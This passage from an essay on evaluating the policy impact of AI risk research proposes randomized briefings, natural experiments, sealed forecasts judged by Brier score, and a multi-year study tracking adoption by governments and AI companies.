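Random assignment deals with hidden differences better than any kind of matching. Experiments have already randomized emails and briefings to state legislators, and researchers could do the same with AI risk analyses. They could test the effect of briefings alone by taking 60 new analyses whose authors agree to take part and choosing 30 by lottery for a series of official briefings. To test the effect of content, they could prepare two versions of one analysis, with and without a draft clause, and randomize which offices receive which.

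Officials talk to one another, so it would be better to randomize whole legislatures or committees than individuals. The groups left out could get their briefing a year later, which would answer the objection that researchers were withholding a warning. The bigger problem is that laws are rare. Sixty analyses might produce two or three adoptions, so the experiment would have to measure earlier steps, such as questions at hearings or draft amendments. There are also too few leading AI developers to randomize, and they watch one another closely.

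New Zealand's parliament selects some members' bills by lot, which creates a natural experiment. A researcher could compare the bills that were drawn with those that weren't to measure the effect of getting onto the agenda. However, very few of these bills are about AI, and all of them already have a legislator behind them. Funders create another natural experiment when they rank applications and fund them in order until the money runs out. Projects just above and just below the cutoff should be of similar quality, so any difference in later uptake probably comes from the funding. However, few funders support enough AI risk research for this comparison to work.

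A third study could use the Hugging Face breach. Some organizations had set their reports' publication dates months ahead, so researchers could compare reports about AI agents that happened to appear just after July 16, 2026 with similar ones from the spring. If timing matters as much as Kingdon thought, the later reports should be adopted more often. However, officials may have gone back to the spring reports after the breach, and there may be only a handful of reports in each group.

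### Forecasts registered in advance

A theory that explains outcomes afterwards should be able to predict some of them. Supporters of each theory could forecast the probability that each analysis will lead to a specified kind of use by a specified date. A third party would keep the forecasts sealed, because publishing a high forecast might draw attention to the analysis and make that use more likely.

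One common measure of accuracy, the *Brier score*, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with 1 for adoption and 0 for non-adoption. Lower scores are better. Suppose users adopt five of 100 analyses. A forecaster who gave every analysis 5 percent would score 0.0475. One who gave 30 percent to ten analyses, three of which were adopted, and 2 percent to the other 90, two of which were adopted, would score about 0.041. The improvement is small, and with only five adoptions it could easily be luck. A forecaster who gave every analysis 0 percent would score 0.05, almost as good as the one who gave them all 5 percent. The test needs several hundred analyses, or an outcome that occurs more often than the passage of a law.

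*Alzheimer's Disease, and Breast and Prostate Cancer Research* describes a machine-learning system that predicts whether a future clinical trial or guideline will cite a paper. A similar system for AI policy would have far fewer examples to learn from.

If nobody could beat the flat 5 percent forecast, that would suggest either that luck plays a large part or that the theories omit something important, but we couldn't tell which from the forecasts alone. Good forecasts would not identify causes either. A forecaster who always gives proposals from famous institutions higher odds may do well because those institutions choose easier proposals, even if fame has no effect.

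### A study that someone could run

These designs work better together. A team could list every AI risk analysis published in English in 2027 and code each one within a month of publication. If there were 400, and two coders each spent two hours on every analysis, the coding would take about 1,600 hours, roughly one person's working year. In early 2028 the team would collect the sealed forecasts. It would also assign briefings by lottery among authors who agreed to take part, and record who received one.

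The team would then track outcomes until the end of 2032, and it should decide in advance how to count them. Damien King, who runs a think tank in Jamaica, recalled a minister who enthusiastically endorsed its report and then implemented none of its recommendations in seven years (On Think Tanks' *Think tanks and impact*). An endorsement should therefore rank well below a changed rule.

| Level of use | Government | Company |
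|---|---|---|
| Changed thinking | An official document adopts the analysis's account of a problem and credits it | A safety policy or system card does the same |
| Attempt | A bill, amendment or consultation contains the proposal | Staff try out a proposed test or safeguard |
| Adoption | A law, regulation or procurement rule contains it | The company commits to it in a published policy |
| Practice | An agency enforces it | The company delays, restricts or changes a model because of it |

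The comparison of seven jurisdictions by Casper and colleagues offers a partial template for studying governments, because it also recorded failures such as Canada's proposed AI and Data Act. The team should also trace indirect citations, since policy documents that cited the maternal-health unit's work were themselves cited 671 times. A second-hand citation would be a lead to investigate but not count as use by itself.

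There is less earlier work to build on for companies. A comment on *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* says that counting companies' safety publications is still the best available way to compare their value. The team could save every version of each developer's safety policy and compare the wording. To study decisions about particular models, it would need staff or embedded evaluators to record the reasons at the time, under an agreement that allowed later publication. *Applying a framework to assess the impact of cardiovascular outcomes improvement research* recommends planning such measurements from the start, because a retrospective review of one research center's first four years could not recover many of them. Companies may refuse, and those that agree may be the ones whose records make them look best.

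Finally, the team would choose up to 20 adopted analyses and match each with an unused one. It would write down the probabilities, then trace both histories through interviews and freedom-of-information requests and search for anyone else who was working on the same proposal. It could report on company policies in 2030, since a company can change its policy in a week, but should wait the full five years before reporting on laws.
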